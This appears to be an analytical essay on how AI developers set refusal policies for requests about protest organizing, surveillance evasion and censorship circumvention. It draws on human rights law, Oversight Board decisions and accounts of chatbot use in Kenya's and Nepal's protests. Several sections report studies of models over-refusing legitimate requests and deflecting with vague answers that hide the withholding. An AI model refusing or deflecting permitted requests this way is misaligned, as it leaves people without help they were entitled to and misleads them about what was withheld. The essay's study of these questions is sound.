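# Refusal Policy for Protest Organizing, Surveillance Evasion and Censorship Circumvention Requests

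## What is being asked and what a refusal policy decides

A refusal policy is the set of decisions an AI developer makes about which requests its model carries out, which it declines, and what it does in between. Anyone who releases a general-purpose language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language) has such a policy, written down or not. The policy is fairly easy to state for requests about bombs or fraud, since nearly every government forbids the same things. It is harder to state for political activity, because organizing a demonstration, avoiding state surveillance and getting around internet censorship are ordinary civic life under some governments and crimes under others. A developer therefore has to decide whether its model should help and by whose standard.

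### The three kinds of request

Protest organizing means bringing people together to express a view in public. In the simplest case, a tenants' association asks a chatbot to plan a march to city hall and write the flyer. Surveillance evasion means keeping the authorities from learning who someone is, where they went or whom they talked to. A tenant planning to join that march might ask how to keep a phone from later revealing who attended. Circumvention means reaching information or services that a network or government blocks. A student might ask how to open a foreign news site that the national network has blocked.

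One person may need all of this help, but the requests differ in collective-action potential, which is how far a request involves organizing other people rather than only stating an opinion. This difference matters because some governments censor on this basis. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on China which found that even very negative criticism of the government can stay online, while censors disproportionately remove content that could help people act together. Such censors look for content like a flyer giving the time and place of a protest. Opening a news site involves only one reader, although that reader may learn there when and where a march will take place.

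### Where a policy takes effect

A developer can shape how a model answers these requests at several points, starting with the training text. Developers select and filter that text, but they do not control who wrote it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models across languages and found a stronger pro-government slant in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, but the paper also found state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to it can make a model portray the promoted leaders and institutions more favorably. These findings concern slant rather than refusal, but they mean that a model's answers to political requests can reflect a leaning that nobody at the company chose.

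Most refusals come from later training. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual steps. In instruction fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example requests paired with ideal responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or other models) rank pairs of responses to the same request, and the model adjusts toward the ones they prefer. The model generalizes from examples rather than following a list of forbidden topics, and it can generalize too far. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites research showing that safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

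Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rulebook as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules or teach something inconsistent with them. The rulebook separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, from defaults, which they can. If refusing to help with an unauthorized march is a default, for example, an activist group could switch it off in its own app.

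Filters are programs separate from the model that scan the request or the draft answer and may block it without explanation. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases received only an error indicating that a safety filter had stopped the request. El Touny describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize published material on Israel's use of AI in Gaza and getting a refusal that cited "blocked content", while three rival chatbots produced summaries. The user could not tell whether a filter, the model's training or a written rule was responsible.

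Finally, a company can restrict use at the account level. Usage policies govern what customers may do with a product, and the company enforces them by monitoring use and acting against accounts that break them. An organizer could therefore get the flyer and still lose access a few days later.

The choice among these points affects how widely a restriction applies. Liu and colleagues observe that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, whereas a restriction trained into the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) applies to every copy that others download and run. Their experiments could not separate the two. They did find that refusal depended on the referent country (the country a request is about, which may not be the one the user is in), even among models with downloadable weights.

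### Help, refusal and what lies between

The tenant who asks how to keep a phone from revealing who attended the march could get four kinds of response. Full help explains the ways a phone reveals its location and what to do about each, including leaving the phone at home. Partial help covers only some of this, such as which settings to change but nothing about the mobile network. A refusal declines to do what the tenant asked. A deflection withholds the help without saying so. It might offer several warm paragraphs on the importance of privacy and a suggestion to consult a lawyer, but nothing the tenant could use for the march.

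Researchers draw these lines in slightly different places, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Pattison and colleagues ask whether the user could act on the response. If not, they call it a hard refusal when the model barely engages and a deflection when it writes at length, and their headline refusal rate includes both. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, has a category of "partial compliance" for answers that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague. Many of these would be deflections under Pattison's stricter test. Li and colleagues judge a response by what it provides, regardless of whether it claims to refuse or comply, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or promise an answer and don't give one. That seems the right rule, since a friendly tone doesn't help a tenant who gets no usable advice.

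Deflection deserves its own name because a vague answer can leave users thinking that nothing better exists, whereas after an open refusal they would know to look elsewhere. Researchers who count only explicit refusals also miss it. Liu and colleagues found that models shifted toward deflection when the requests were in Chinese.

The reason a model gives for refusing also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish models that give no reason, that say they are unable to help, that cite company policy, and that call the request wrong or illegal. Most of the models they tested mainly gave the last kind of reason. That may be appropriate for a harmful prompt, but when the request is for help with a march, it puts the blame on the organizer and may presuppose that the law in question should be obeyed.

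In all of these cases the model only writes, whereas an AI agent acts on the user's behalf by sending emails, filing forms and changing settings. When a model drafts the notice that goes to the police before a march, the organizer can read it and reconsider, but an agent files the notice itself. In some countries this is routine paperwork, but in others it gives the authorities an organizer's name, and that can't be undone. OpenAI tells its models, when they act, to minimize irreversible steps, keep actions in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises. A policy could reasonably allow full help with a draft and still require an agent to check with the user before sending it.

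### Two ways to be wrong

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the right policy would allow, and wrongful help means carrying out one that it would not allow.

Over-refusal harms the user and the people the user was trying to reach. Pattison and colleagues tried to measure it by writing 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule no longer warranted obedience for one of four reasons: an illegitimate body had imposed it, its content was indefensible, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. Across 18 versions of commercial and open models, the models withheld help from 75.4% of those requests. An automated check flagged more than half of the cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still withheld help in 59.6% of the rest. The rules came from landlords, employers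 and schools as well as governments, so the study doesn't measure how often models refuse political requests, but it does show that over-refusal is common when a request involves real rule-breaking.

Wrongful help mostly harms people who never spoke to the model, such as a bystander hurt by a crowd that the model's flyer incited to violence, or the victim of an attacker who used the model's advice about phones to hide from a legitimate investigation. It can also harm the user and everyone who follows the user if the model confidently recommends a route that ends in a police cordon.

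Simply refusing less tends to reduce one error and increase the other. In the Blind Refusal test, xAI's Grok 4 gave usable help in 58.0% of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience, the highest rate of any model. It also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, where the rule was just and properly applied, compared with an average of 4.2% across all models. A good policy has to distinguish between these cases, and no model in the test did that well.

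The size of either error depends on uplift, which is how much a model's help adds to what the user could do without it. If a model refuses to write a flyer, an experienced campaigner loses ten minutes, but a first-time organizer with no one safe to ask may be unable to hold the march. Likewise, giving a bad actor information that is on the first page of any search engine's results adds little harm.

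Developers face more pressure to avoid wrongly answering a request than to avoid wrongly refusing one. Other people can find and count deleted social media posts, but, as Liu and colleagues note, only the user who receives a refusal sees it. If a model produces prohibited content, the company can face legal trouble, which gives it a reason to refuse more than the law requires. Policies therefore probably err toward refusal, even where nobody intended that.

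### A standard from outside the model

Calling an answer wrongful takes a standard. One candidate is local law, the law in force where the user is or where the activity would take place. The main alternative is a treaty, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), usually shortened to ICCPR. Three of its articles match the three kinds of request fairly closely:

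- Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy and correspondence, which covers the phone.
- Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", which covers the foreign news site.
- Article 21 recognizes the right of peaceful assembly, which covers the march.

The ICCPR places its duties on states, so a company that measures its model against the treaty does so voluntarily. However, the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the treaty, states in *General comment No. 37 on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020) that businesses have a responsibility to respect the right. The Committee reads article 21 as also covering planning an assembly, publicizing it (with flyers, for example) and traveling to it.

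Governments may restrict expression and assembly only if the restriction is set out in law, serves an aim that the treaty lists, and is necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out this three-part test for expression, and much the same test applies to assembly. Suppose a city government uses powers in a published statute to ban all demonstrations in the capital for six months and gives public order as its reason.

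The ban passes the first part because it is based in law, public, and precise enough for anyone to know what it forbids. It passes the second because public order is on the treaty's closed list of aims, along with national security, public safety, public health or morals, and the rights of others. It fails the third, which requires the authorities to use the least intrusive measure that would work and to assess each assembly individually. The Committee presumes blanket restrictions to be disproportionate and says that, as a general rule, a government may not ban all assemblies in its capital. A cap on the number of people crossing a weak bridge would have a good chance of passing, because it is narrow and addresses a specific danger.

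People who march despite the six-month ban break local law, but the ICCPR still protects them as long as they are peaceful. Under the Committee's reading of article 21, an assembly loses protection if it is violent, but not merely because it breaches domestic requirements. The Committee defines violence as physical force likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property, and does not count blocked traffic or some shoving.

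Article 17, which protects privacy, has no explicit clause on permitted limits, as the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) points out. The limits therefore depend on how the words "arbitrary or unlawful" are interpreted. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) holds that interference can be arbitrary even when a statute authorizes it, and UN bodies have since drawn from the article much the same requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality. So even if a valid law lets police track every phone near a march, the tracking may still be unjustified.

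### One request in three capitals

An organizer tells a chatbot that about 400 people will march in two weeks to demand the health minister's resignation over hospital closures. The organizer wants a flyer, a route from the main station to the ministry, and a plan for twenty volunteer marshals to keep the crowd together and off the tram tracks. Nothing in the request suggests violence, and the Human Rights Committee considers it good practice to appoint marshals where an assembly needs them. We can imagine the same request coming from three invented capitals.

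| | Permissive capital | Restrictive capital | Backsliding capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on marches | Organizers notify the police | Organizers need a permit, which critics never get | Organizers notify the police, who since last year can forbid a march on vague grounds of public order |
| Criticizing a minister | Lawful | A crime that prosecutors actively pursue | Lawful on paper, with two prosecutions pending under a revived insult law |
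| Courts | Strike down unjustified bans | Uphold every ban | Struck down bans until the government replaced several judges; now hard to predict |
| Risk to a marshal | A small fine for ignoring police directions | Prison as a co-organizer | Unknown until a court rules |

The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" follow *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study sorted jurisdictions by whether they actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Political scientists call it "backsliding" when an elected government gradually weakens the courts and other checks on its power.

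In the permissive capital, local law and the ICCPR agree. In the restrictive capital they conflict, and both refusing and helping carry higher stakes. The organizer there has few other sources of help, and the flyer could be used as evidence against everyone whose phone holds a copy. In the backsliding capital, local law itself is in dispute, so a model that defers to the police ban this month may be deferring to a ban that a court strikes down next month, or one that the court would have struck down with its former judges.

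The model may have none of this information, because it often has only the conversation to go on and the request can be worded identically in all three capitals. The organizer may not name the city, or may be writing from exile about a march in a country they have left. Even when the location is known, the central question is still whether the organizer should receive the same flyer, route and marshal plan in all three capitals and, if not, what justifies the difference.

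## What activists have used chatbots for

The march on the health ministry is invented, but the best-documented real cases come from Kenya in 2024 and 2025 and from Nepal in September 2025, where young people protested against their governments and police fired on them. In both countries organizers used chatbots mainly to explain documents and to draft or test messages. They used social media and messaging apps, as movements did before chatbots, to call people onto the streets, agree on meeting points and warn each other about the police.

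### Kenya: explaining a tax bill

In June 2024 Kenya's parliament was considering a Finance Bill that would have raised an extra 346 billion shillings (about $2.67 billion) in taxes. On June 13 the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi announced the Finance Bill GPT, a custom GPT, which is a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and documents. Musau (2024), in *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*, reports that Onkundi gave it the bill and some press articles. People could ask it what a clause meant for them. Pulse Kenya gives the example of asking how the bill would affect young people working remotely for foreign companies.

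Other developers copied the idea. Within weeks there were custom GPTs about a bill on the state's technology authority and about the new health insurance fund, and Onkundi had added a guide to parts of the constitution and the penal code. As the protests turned against the whole government, an X user released the Corrupt Politicians GPT. It used the web to list a named politician's corruption scandals chronologically, gave sources, and noted whether the politician had been cleared.

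Musau says all of these tools ran on ChatGPT, but Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* describes chatbots built on open-source frameworks. This matters for a refusal policy because, if Musau is right, OpenAI could have switched the tools off under its usage policies, whereas no company can withdraw an open model that a developer has already downloaded.

Activists used ordinary chatbots too. According to Global Voices, they used ChatGPT to turn the bill's legal language into short questions and answers for WhatsApp and bulk text messages. *Digital Ruptures* (Mwaura, 2025), a study based on public online activity and documents, reports that they also used chatbots for slogans, music and satirical images. Pulse Kenya reported that one AI-made song about the bill drew close to a million views.

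Coordinators circulated the personal mobile numbers of members of parliament, who then received thousands of identical texts. Some phone batteries ran down in under 15 minutes. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that the Finance Bill GPT also gave out lawmakers' numbers, so AI had some part in this, though copying and pasting the same text doesn't require a language model.

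In 2025 the developer Rose Njeri built a website that let people send an objection to parliament's finance committee in a few clicks, using an editable template. The authorities arrested her and brought cybercrime charges, but a Nairobi court threw them out because they did not describe an offense, according to Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government*. The site was a simple email form, not an AI tool. An organizer could now ask a chatbot to write the code for a similar form, and the request would look like a coding task rather than a political one.

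Police used live ammunition against protesters, especially when demonstrators stormed parliament on June 25, 2024. The next day, President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill. Waging Nonviolence's *How Gen Z movements around the globe shared tactics and challenges* (2025) cites Amnesty International's count of more than 100 deaths and 3,000 arrests between June 2024 and July 2025.

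### Nepal: slogans, a shortlist and arson

On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, saying the companies had failed to register locally. The block came as posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children spread. Downloads of VPNs, which people use to reach blocked sites, rose by 8,000% within days, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*.

Ayush Basyal, a student who helped organize the first march, told Nieman Reports that the team had tested memes on ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might catch on as slogans. CIVICUS Lens, the analysis site of an international civil society alliance, goes further and credits ChatGPT with helping to produce social media material that went viral and drew in protesters, but it gives no examples or figures. Basyal's narrower account is easier to trust because he took part in the work.

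The planning took place on Discord, a group chat app popular with gamers. CIVICUS Lens lists Discord among the blocked platforms, but Nieman Reports says it was not blocked at first. Some organizers posted checklists telling marchers to bring sunblock and water, and stressed that the protest would be peaceful. Anonymous accounts shared tips for violence, and people in the chats asked how to make Molotov cocktails. As far as Nieman Reports describes, they were asking each other, not a chatbot.

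On September 8 thousands marched toward parliament and overran a police barrier. Some threw bricks, police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. On September 9 crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court, several ministries and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. The Nation (2025), an American magazine, reports that mobs beat some politicians and that at least 72 people died in total, most of them protesters killed by police. CIVICUS Lens estimates 75 deaths.

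Organizers blame outsiders for the destruction. Aakriti Ghimire, one of the organizers, told Waging Nonviolence that visibly older people with political motives had hijacked the protest. That may be true of much of the arson, though violent advice had also circulated online before anyone marched. None of these accounts connects the AI-tested slogans to the fires. When a student asked a model to compare two slogans on September 6, neither could have predicted what would happen three days later.

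The protesters also used ChatGPT to look for an interim leader. The Times reported that members of a forum called Youths Against Corruption asked it for candidates, then asked it to debate their strengths and weaknesses. Its list included an engineer, a former education minister, the mayor of Kathmandu and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. Karki became interim prime minister on September 12, and later accounts exaggerated ChatGPT's role, including Charter 97's *The Leader Of Nepal's "Z Revolution" Was Chosen Using ChatGPT* (2025).

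The other accounts don't support that headline. CIVICUS Lens reports that over 10,000 people took part in choosing a candidate on Discord, where they discussed at least one politician who was not among the four The Times listed. The army said it had been in touch with the chat's organizers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Members of Hami Nepal, a group that had used Discord to call people to the march, told the Reuters reporters Ahmed and Mukherjee that its leaders had persuaded the president and the army chief to appoint Karki. ChatGPT supplied names and arguments to some of the participants and may have influenced them, but it did not choose the prime minister.

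### Which tasks went to a chatbot

Freddy Guevara, a Venezuelan opposition politician who lost three years of freedom for political activism, wrote *Using AI Now to Improve Movements' Effectiveness*, a guide for organizers. He recommends using AI to learn about past movements, prepare training materials, plan, summarize feedback from supporters, and communicate. For planning, he suggests asking a model to critique a strategy, for example by explaining why it could fail. These recommendations are one experienced activist's view of what is useful. Organizers in Kenya and Nepal are known to have used AI for a narrower range of tasks.

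| Task | With generative AI | With people and older platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining law | Custom GPTs for bills and statutes; plain-language questions and answers (Musau, Global Voices) | Volunteers' TikTok videos going through the bill (Global Voices) |
| Drafting and images | Slogan tests in Nepal (Nieman Reports); songs and satire in Kenya (Mwaura) | Posters by volunteer graphic designers (Semafor) |
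| Translation | Some translation of policy texts (Mwaura) | TikTok videos in local languages and sign language (Semafor) |
| Logistics | Lawmakers' phone numbers (Semafor) | Discord in Nepal (Nieman Reports); WhatsApp and X in Kenya |
| Security advice | None reported | Voice channels on police movements in Kenya (Semafor); hospital numbers in Nepal (Ahmed and Mukherjee) |

The division is clearest in logistics. The magazine SAAG describes WhatsApp groups in Kenya where people set meeting points, mapped routes and arranged water and medical supplies. These tasks are most of what the organizer in the invented capitals wanted from a chatbot. When mobile data slowed around parliament, protesters switched to Zello, an app that turns phones into walkie-talkies, to share where police were using tear gas and which streets were safe, information a chatbot could not have had.

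People did much of the translating, which is more surprising because language models are good at it. This was probably because Kenya has 68 recognized languages and the models of 2024 handled few of them well. *Turning Point*, a thesis on Kenyan data journalism discussed below, also found a shortage of local training data and tools.

The lack of examples under security advice is harder to interpret. Reporters can find a custom GPT because it is public and its maker wants attention, but a private question about how to keep a phone from revealing its location leaves nothing for them to find. The lack of reported refusals is also hard to interpret. Musau, Semafor and Global Voices don't mention a chatbot turning anyone away, but journalists write about the tools that worked, and an organizer who was refused probably asked a friend instead.

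Activists elsewhere have used AI in ways that don't fit neatly into any of these rows. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), a report on a workshop of scholars, technologists and organizers at Harvard, mentions a fake chatbot candidate used to protest limits on electoral opposition in Belarus, and AI newscasters used to report on repression in Venezuela during President Nicolás Maduro's 2024 crackdown. In both cases an AI-made figure appeared in public, whereas people in Kenya and Nepal mostly used AI to prepare what they would say.

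### Where the help caused harm

Chatbots can explain laws wrongly, and neither Musau nor Nation reports how often the Finance Bill GPT's answers were correct. *Turning Point* (2025), a thesis at Charles University in Prague, gives some indirect evidence from interviews with three technologists and 15 experienced Kenyan data journalists. The journalists' work also involves making complicated documents understandable, so they were well placed to check the protest GPTs. Most of them did not use the tools in their reporting, partly because they feared spreading false information and partly because of privacy concerns.

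How much harm an error does depends on the tool. If the Finance Bill GPT got the tax on bread wrong, a protester would repeat a bad number until someone corrected it. If the Corrupt Politicians GPT confused two people with the same surname, it would accuse an innocent person of a crime during an angry protest movement. Chenoweth and colleagues see a worse danger in using chatbots for strategy. Models invent facts and tend to agree with the user, and civil resistance can be so risky that activists who rely on models for major decisions could die.

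Harassment is another problem. Kenyan protesters compiled databases of businesses that politicians owned, and Semafor reports that those businesses faced boycotts and attacks. People put the databases together, but collecting ownership details from public records is an ordinary task for a chatbot. The same list can be used for a boycott, which is a normal form of protest, or for an attack on a shop. The legislators' phone numbers raise a similar difficulty. Global Voices calls the flood of texts "digital petitioning", which seems fair for an office line but less so for thousands of texts to a personal phone.

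Activists suffered the most serious harm. Global Voices reports the abduction and torture of Billy Mwangi, a student who posted an AI-generated satire of Ruto, and calls it one of at least 82 such incidents. Mwaura uses the same figure for forced disappearances in general and says that only several had a public link to satire. In Nepal, organizers faced harassment and blame after the unrest, and some viral posts were later deleted. The danger in these cases came from publishing under a traceable name, so a model could have reduced it with a warning when the user asked for the image. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) documents that activists were also targets of AI-made content.

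### How much the chatbots added

Nation claims that the Finance Bill GPT answered over 50,000 questions within weeks and turned a confused generation into an informed force that made the government retreat. *The Dawn of Generative AI-Enabled Political Activism* (2026), in the *Social Science Computer Review*, presents the case as an example of young Kenyans using ChatGPT and protest GPTs to mobilize.

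Fifty thousand questions is a lot for one engineer's side project but small next to the rest of the movement. A single live audio discussion on X drew over 100,000 participants, according to Global Voices' *Young Kenyans use technology to mobilize against finance bill amid disinformation surge* (2024). Ruto's announcement came only 13 days after the chatbot's launch. Ibrahim (2026) traces the protests to a decade of earlier mobilization in *Kenya's Digital Mobilisation*. Volunteers on TikTok were also explaining the same clauses without a chatbot.

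A better argument for AI's influence is that retweets can carry one clear explanation from a chatbot to far more people than ever used it. An analysis of 25 million protest-related posts, which Global Voices cites, found that only 2.8% were original and almost 90% were retweets. The figures don't show which original posts drew on AI, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured.

Comparison with other countries suggests a small effect. Waging Nonviolence interviewed organizers and participants from several recent youth uprisings, including those in Bangladesh, Madagascar, Morocco and Peru. They describe mobilizing through TikTok, Instagram, X and similar platforms, and the article never mentions AI. That omission is weak evidence, but a Moroccan activist also said that conditions were so dire that the call to protest "didn't need a lot of persuasion," and better slogans add little where that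 is true.

*The First Mass Protest on Threads* (Weener and Chang, 2026) analyzed 62,321 posts and 21,572 images about Taiwan's 2024 Bluebird protests from Threads, Meta's short-message platform. Photographs of people drew the largest share of views, likes and reposts. Other images, many of them AI-generated animals that symbolized the movement, did relatively better on reposts than on views. Weener and Chang interpret this as a sign that people used them to mobilize others. Opponents used the same cute style to mock the ruling party with toads and goblins. The study measured only online attention, so it doesn't show whether any image led someone to protest in person.

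Movements were also slow to adopt the technology. Chenoweth observed this in early 2025 in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* and suggested that many activists didn't know what the tools could do, while much of their discussion was about the surveillance that AI makes possible. In their 2026 report, Chenoweth and colleagues found that activists were increasingly using AI and experimenting with a broad range of tools. They also note that agents that can do complex work on their own have overtaken the basic chatbots of a few years ago. The Kenyan and Nepalese cases are therefore better evidence of what organizers did with the models of 2024 and 2025 than of what they could do now.

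Kenya also had many software developers, lawyers offering free aid and other volunteers, so any one chatbot probably gave activists there modest extra help, though more to those who had no one else to ask.

Some organizers already use chatbots for more than explaining and drafting. Chenoweth and colleagues describe chatbots that write to supporters, adapt the call to action to each reply, and follow up on their own to make sure people do what they planned. Practitioners who tried them were surprised that many recipients responded well even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. It is still unknown whether this increases protest turnout. The working group that grew out of the workshop planned to rigorously evaluate promising tools in the fall and winter of 2026.

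## Helping to organize a demonstration

As chatbots take on more of the logistics that people in Kenya and Nepal handled themselves, developers have to decide how much help to allow. Human rights law gives fairly detailed guidance to states, which allow, restrict or punish demonstrations, but it needs some adapting for developers, which only decide whether their models will assist with them.

### What counts as a peaceful assembly

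In its general comment on article 21 of the ICCPR, the UN Human Rights Committee describes a peaceful assembly as a non-violent gathering for a specific purpose, usually to express something. It can be a march, a sit-in, a vigil or a flash mob, in a public square or a private hall. Foreigners, undocumented migrants and stateless people have the same right as citizens to take part.

An assembly stops being peaceful only when the violence within it is widespread and serious, and the Committee presumes peacefulness where the line is unclear. If three of the 400 people marching on the health ministry throw bottles at the police, those three may lose the protection of article 21, but the other 397 keep it. Violence by the police, agents provocateurs or a hostile crowd doesn't count against the marchers.

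The Committee doesn't count blocked traffic as violence. It also treats assemblies as a legitimate use of the streets and says people should, as far as possible, be able to gather within "sight and sound" of those they want to reach. A march along a footpath outside the capital would delay nobody, but the health minister wouldn't see or hear it, so businesses and the public have to put up with some disruption.

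Article 21 also protects people who take part online and the messages that participants send each other before and during a march. States may not cut internet connections to hinder an assembly, and they should make sure that internet intermediaries don't unduly restrict one. The Committee wrote this in 2020 and did not mention chatbots, so it is unclear whether a model's developer counts as an intermediary, but Article 21 protects the planning whether or not the organizer uses a model.

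### Notice, permission and deliberate lawbreaking

Organizers tell the authorities about a march under a notification system and ask for permission under an authorization system. The Committee accepts notification as far as it helps the authorities facilitate the march and protect other people's rights, for example by redirecting traffic. It says that having to ask permission undermines the idea of a basic right. Where permits are still required, officials must grant them as a matter of course unless they have compelling reasons not to. In the restrictive capital, where critics never get a permit, the permit system therefore works as a ban on their marches.

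Organizers of a spontaneous protest don't have to give notice if there is no time, and notice rules should exempt gatherings that will barely affect anyone else. In the Committee's view, even where a notice requirement is justified, failing to meet it does not make taking part unlawful, and police may not disperse the crowd or arrest people for that reason alone. The authorities may impose an administrative penalty on the organizers only if they can justify it. So if an organizer mentions that nobody has told the police, the model has reason to explain the rule and offer to draft the notice, but not to refuse to help with the flyer.

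Civil disobedience means openly and peacefully breaking a law to make a political point. The Committee says such campaigns "can be covered by article 21, provided that they are non-violent". Even then, it expects organizers and participants to comply with legal requirements. It lets the authorities penalize them for their own unlawful conduct, for example by fining someone who sits down in the ministry's lobby, if the penalties are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

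Whether a tactic is illegal therefore matters less for deciding if a model should help than for deciding what it should tell the organizer. The organizer needs to know the likely charge and who could face it.

### Where protection stops

The Committee gives three grounds for treating particular participants as violent, and requires credible evidence for each:

- They are inciting others to use violence, and the incitement is likely to cause it.
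- They have violent intentions and plan to act on them.
- Their violence is imminent.

If such conduct is clearly widespread, article 21 no longer protects participation in the gathering.

Article 20 of the ICCPR also excludes certain messages. States must prohibit propaganda for war, and they must prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Governments have applied the second rule badly. Experts convened by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, found that real incitement often goes unpunished while officials use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. Their response was the Rabat Plan of Action, adopted in Morocco in 2012 and published in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). It proposes six factors for deciding whether a statement is a crime:

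- **Context:** the social and political situation at the time.
- **Speaker:** the person's standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** whether the person meant to incite. Recklessness is not enough.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the words were.
- **Extent:** how widely they spread, and whether the audience had the means to act on them.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability of action against the target group.

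*Threshold Test* (2022), a one-page guide to the plan, specifies that a statement must meet all six before it amounts to a criminal offense.

American law uses a different test, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said on film that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people, and that Black people should be returned to Africa and Jews to Israel. An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. It also distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is justified from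 "preparing a group for violent action".

The two standards differ most on hatred. Unlike *Brandenburg*, Article 20 covers incitement to discrimination or hostility even if nobody breaks a law. The Klan leader went free in the United States, but a court applying the Rabat factors would have had to weigh his call to expel two groups, made among armed men and in front of a television camera. It could have convicted him if it thought action against those groups was reasonably probable.

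On other points the American test covers more. *Brandenburg* applies whoever the target is, while Article 20 deals only with national, racial and religious hatred. Article 20 therefore does not cover a call to beat up the health minister over hospital closures, although states can still restrict that call to protect public order and the rights of others. The American test's phrase "lawless action" also has no exception for peaceful lawbreaking, so as worded, a state could punish a speaker who successfully urges a crowd to sit down on the tram tracks right now. The UN Committee may consider the same sit-in protected.

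Both tests determine when a state may punish a speaker. A developer that declines to write a hateful leaflet doesn't imprison anyone, so it can reasonably decline at a lower threshold. The American imminence requirement is especially unsuitable for a model, because organizers usually ask for help days or weeks ahead. If someone wants a flyer telling people to bring petrol bombs to a protest two weeks away, the model should refuse even though the violence isn't imminent. Intent and the likelihood of harm are more useful guides than imminence.

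### How the Oversight Board has drawn the line

The Oversight Board applies the Rabat factors to posts on Meta's platforms, where the penalty is removal rather than prison. Its decisions are therefore closer to a developer's situation than court judgments are.

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption included the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but is used by Iranian protesters to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta's moderators removed the post under a rule against the words "death to" when the target was on a confidential list of high-risk people, including heads of state. Meta restored the post only in August, after the annual day around which critics of the compulsory hijab organize protests.

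The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) found that the post should not have been removed, because its author was not a public figure, other people would not have read it as a call to kill, and violence was unlikely to follow. The Board also concluded that no universal rule on "death to" could work. The same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would be far more dangerous, because he was the subject of a religious edict and someone had recently tried to kill him. The Board also would not excuse "death to" statements about politicians during events like the January 6 riot in Washington.

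The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) dealt with the opposite mistake. In August 2024, during a week of anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant riots, a user shared an image of a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. The post gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle, with the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again". Meta left it up because it saw no threat and no target. The Board disagreed and read the post as a call to continue the riots, because rioters had already attacked a hotel housing asylum seekers and set fire to a library. It accepted that, on its own, "Enough Is Enough" could be a non-violent statement about immigration.

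The Board did not require a post to meet every Rabat factor. The Newcastle post had fewer than 1,000 views, but the Board reasoned that even an obscure person's post could go viral and do great harm during severe disorder.

Telling people where to go can be equally ambiguous. The Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023) concerned a video in which a general told people to "go to the National Congress and the Supreme Court". Organizers of ordinary marches often give similar directions. According to Meta's *Video of Brazilian General's Speech*, the post also called for a "siege" of Congress as "the last alternative" and showed a fire raging in the square outside. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up.

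Meta still makes the first kind of mistake. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers four posts from 2025 that the company wrongly removed. In one, a Pakistani user cursed officials who take bribes for government jobs. Meta first translated the curse as asking God to "drown" them, and later corrected the word to "damn". The Board presents the removals as part of a continuing pattern of restricting political speech, though four posts can't establish an error rate and the decision sets no precedent.

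A model that looks for violent words would wrongly refuse to help with the Iranian slogan and wrongly help with a Newcastle flyer whose text contained only a time, a place and a hashtag.

### Seven requests, from a flyer to weapons

Suppose the organizer of the march on the health ministry returns with harder requests. The answers below apply the ICCPR standards and do not address whether local law should override them.

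| Request | What a model can help with | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flyer | Text, layout and slogans, including harsh criticism of the minister | The flyer urges violence, or people would read it as a call to join attacks already under way |
| A route and marshals | Timings, exits, first aid points and a briefing for marshals | The route leads to people the crowd means to harm |
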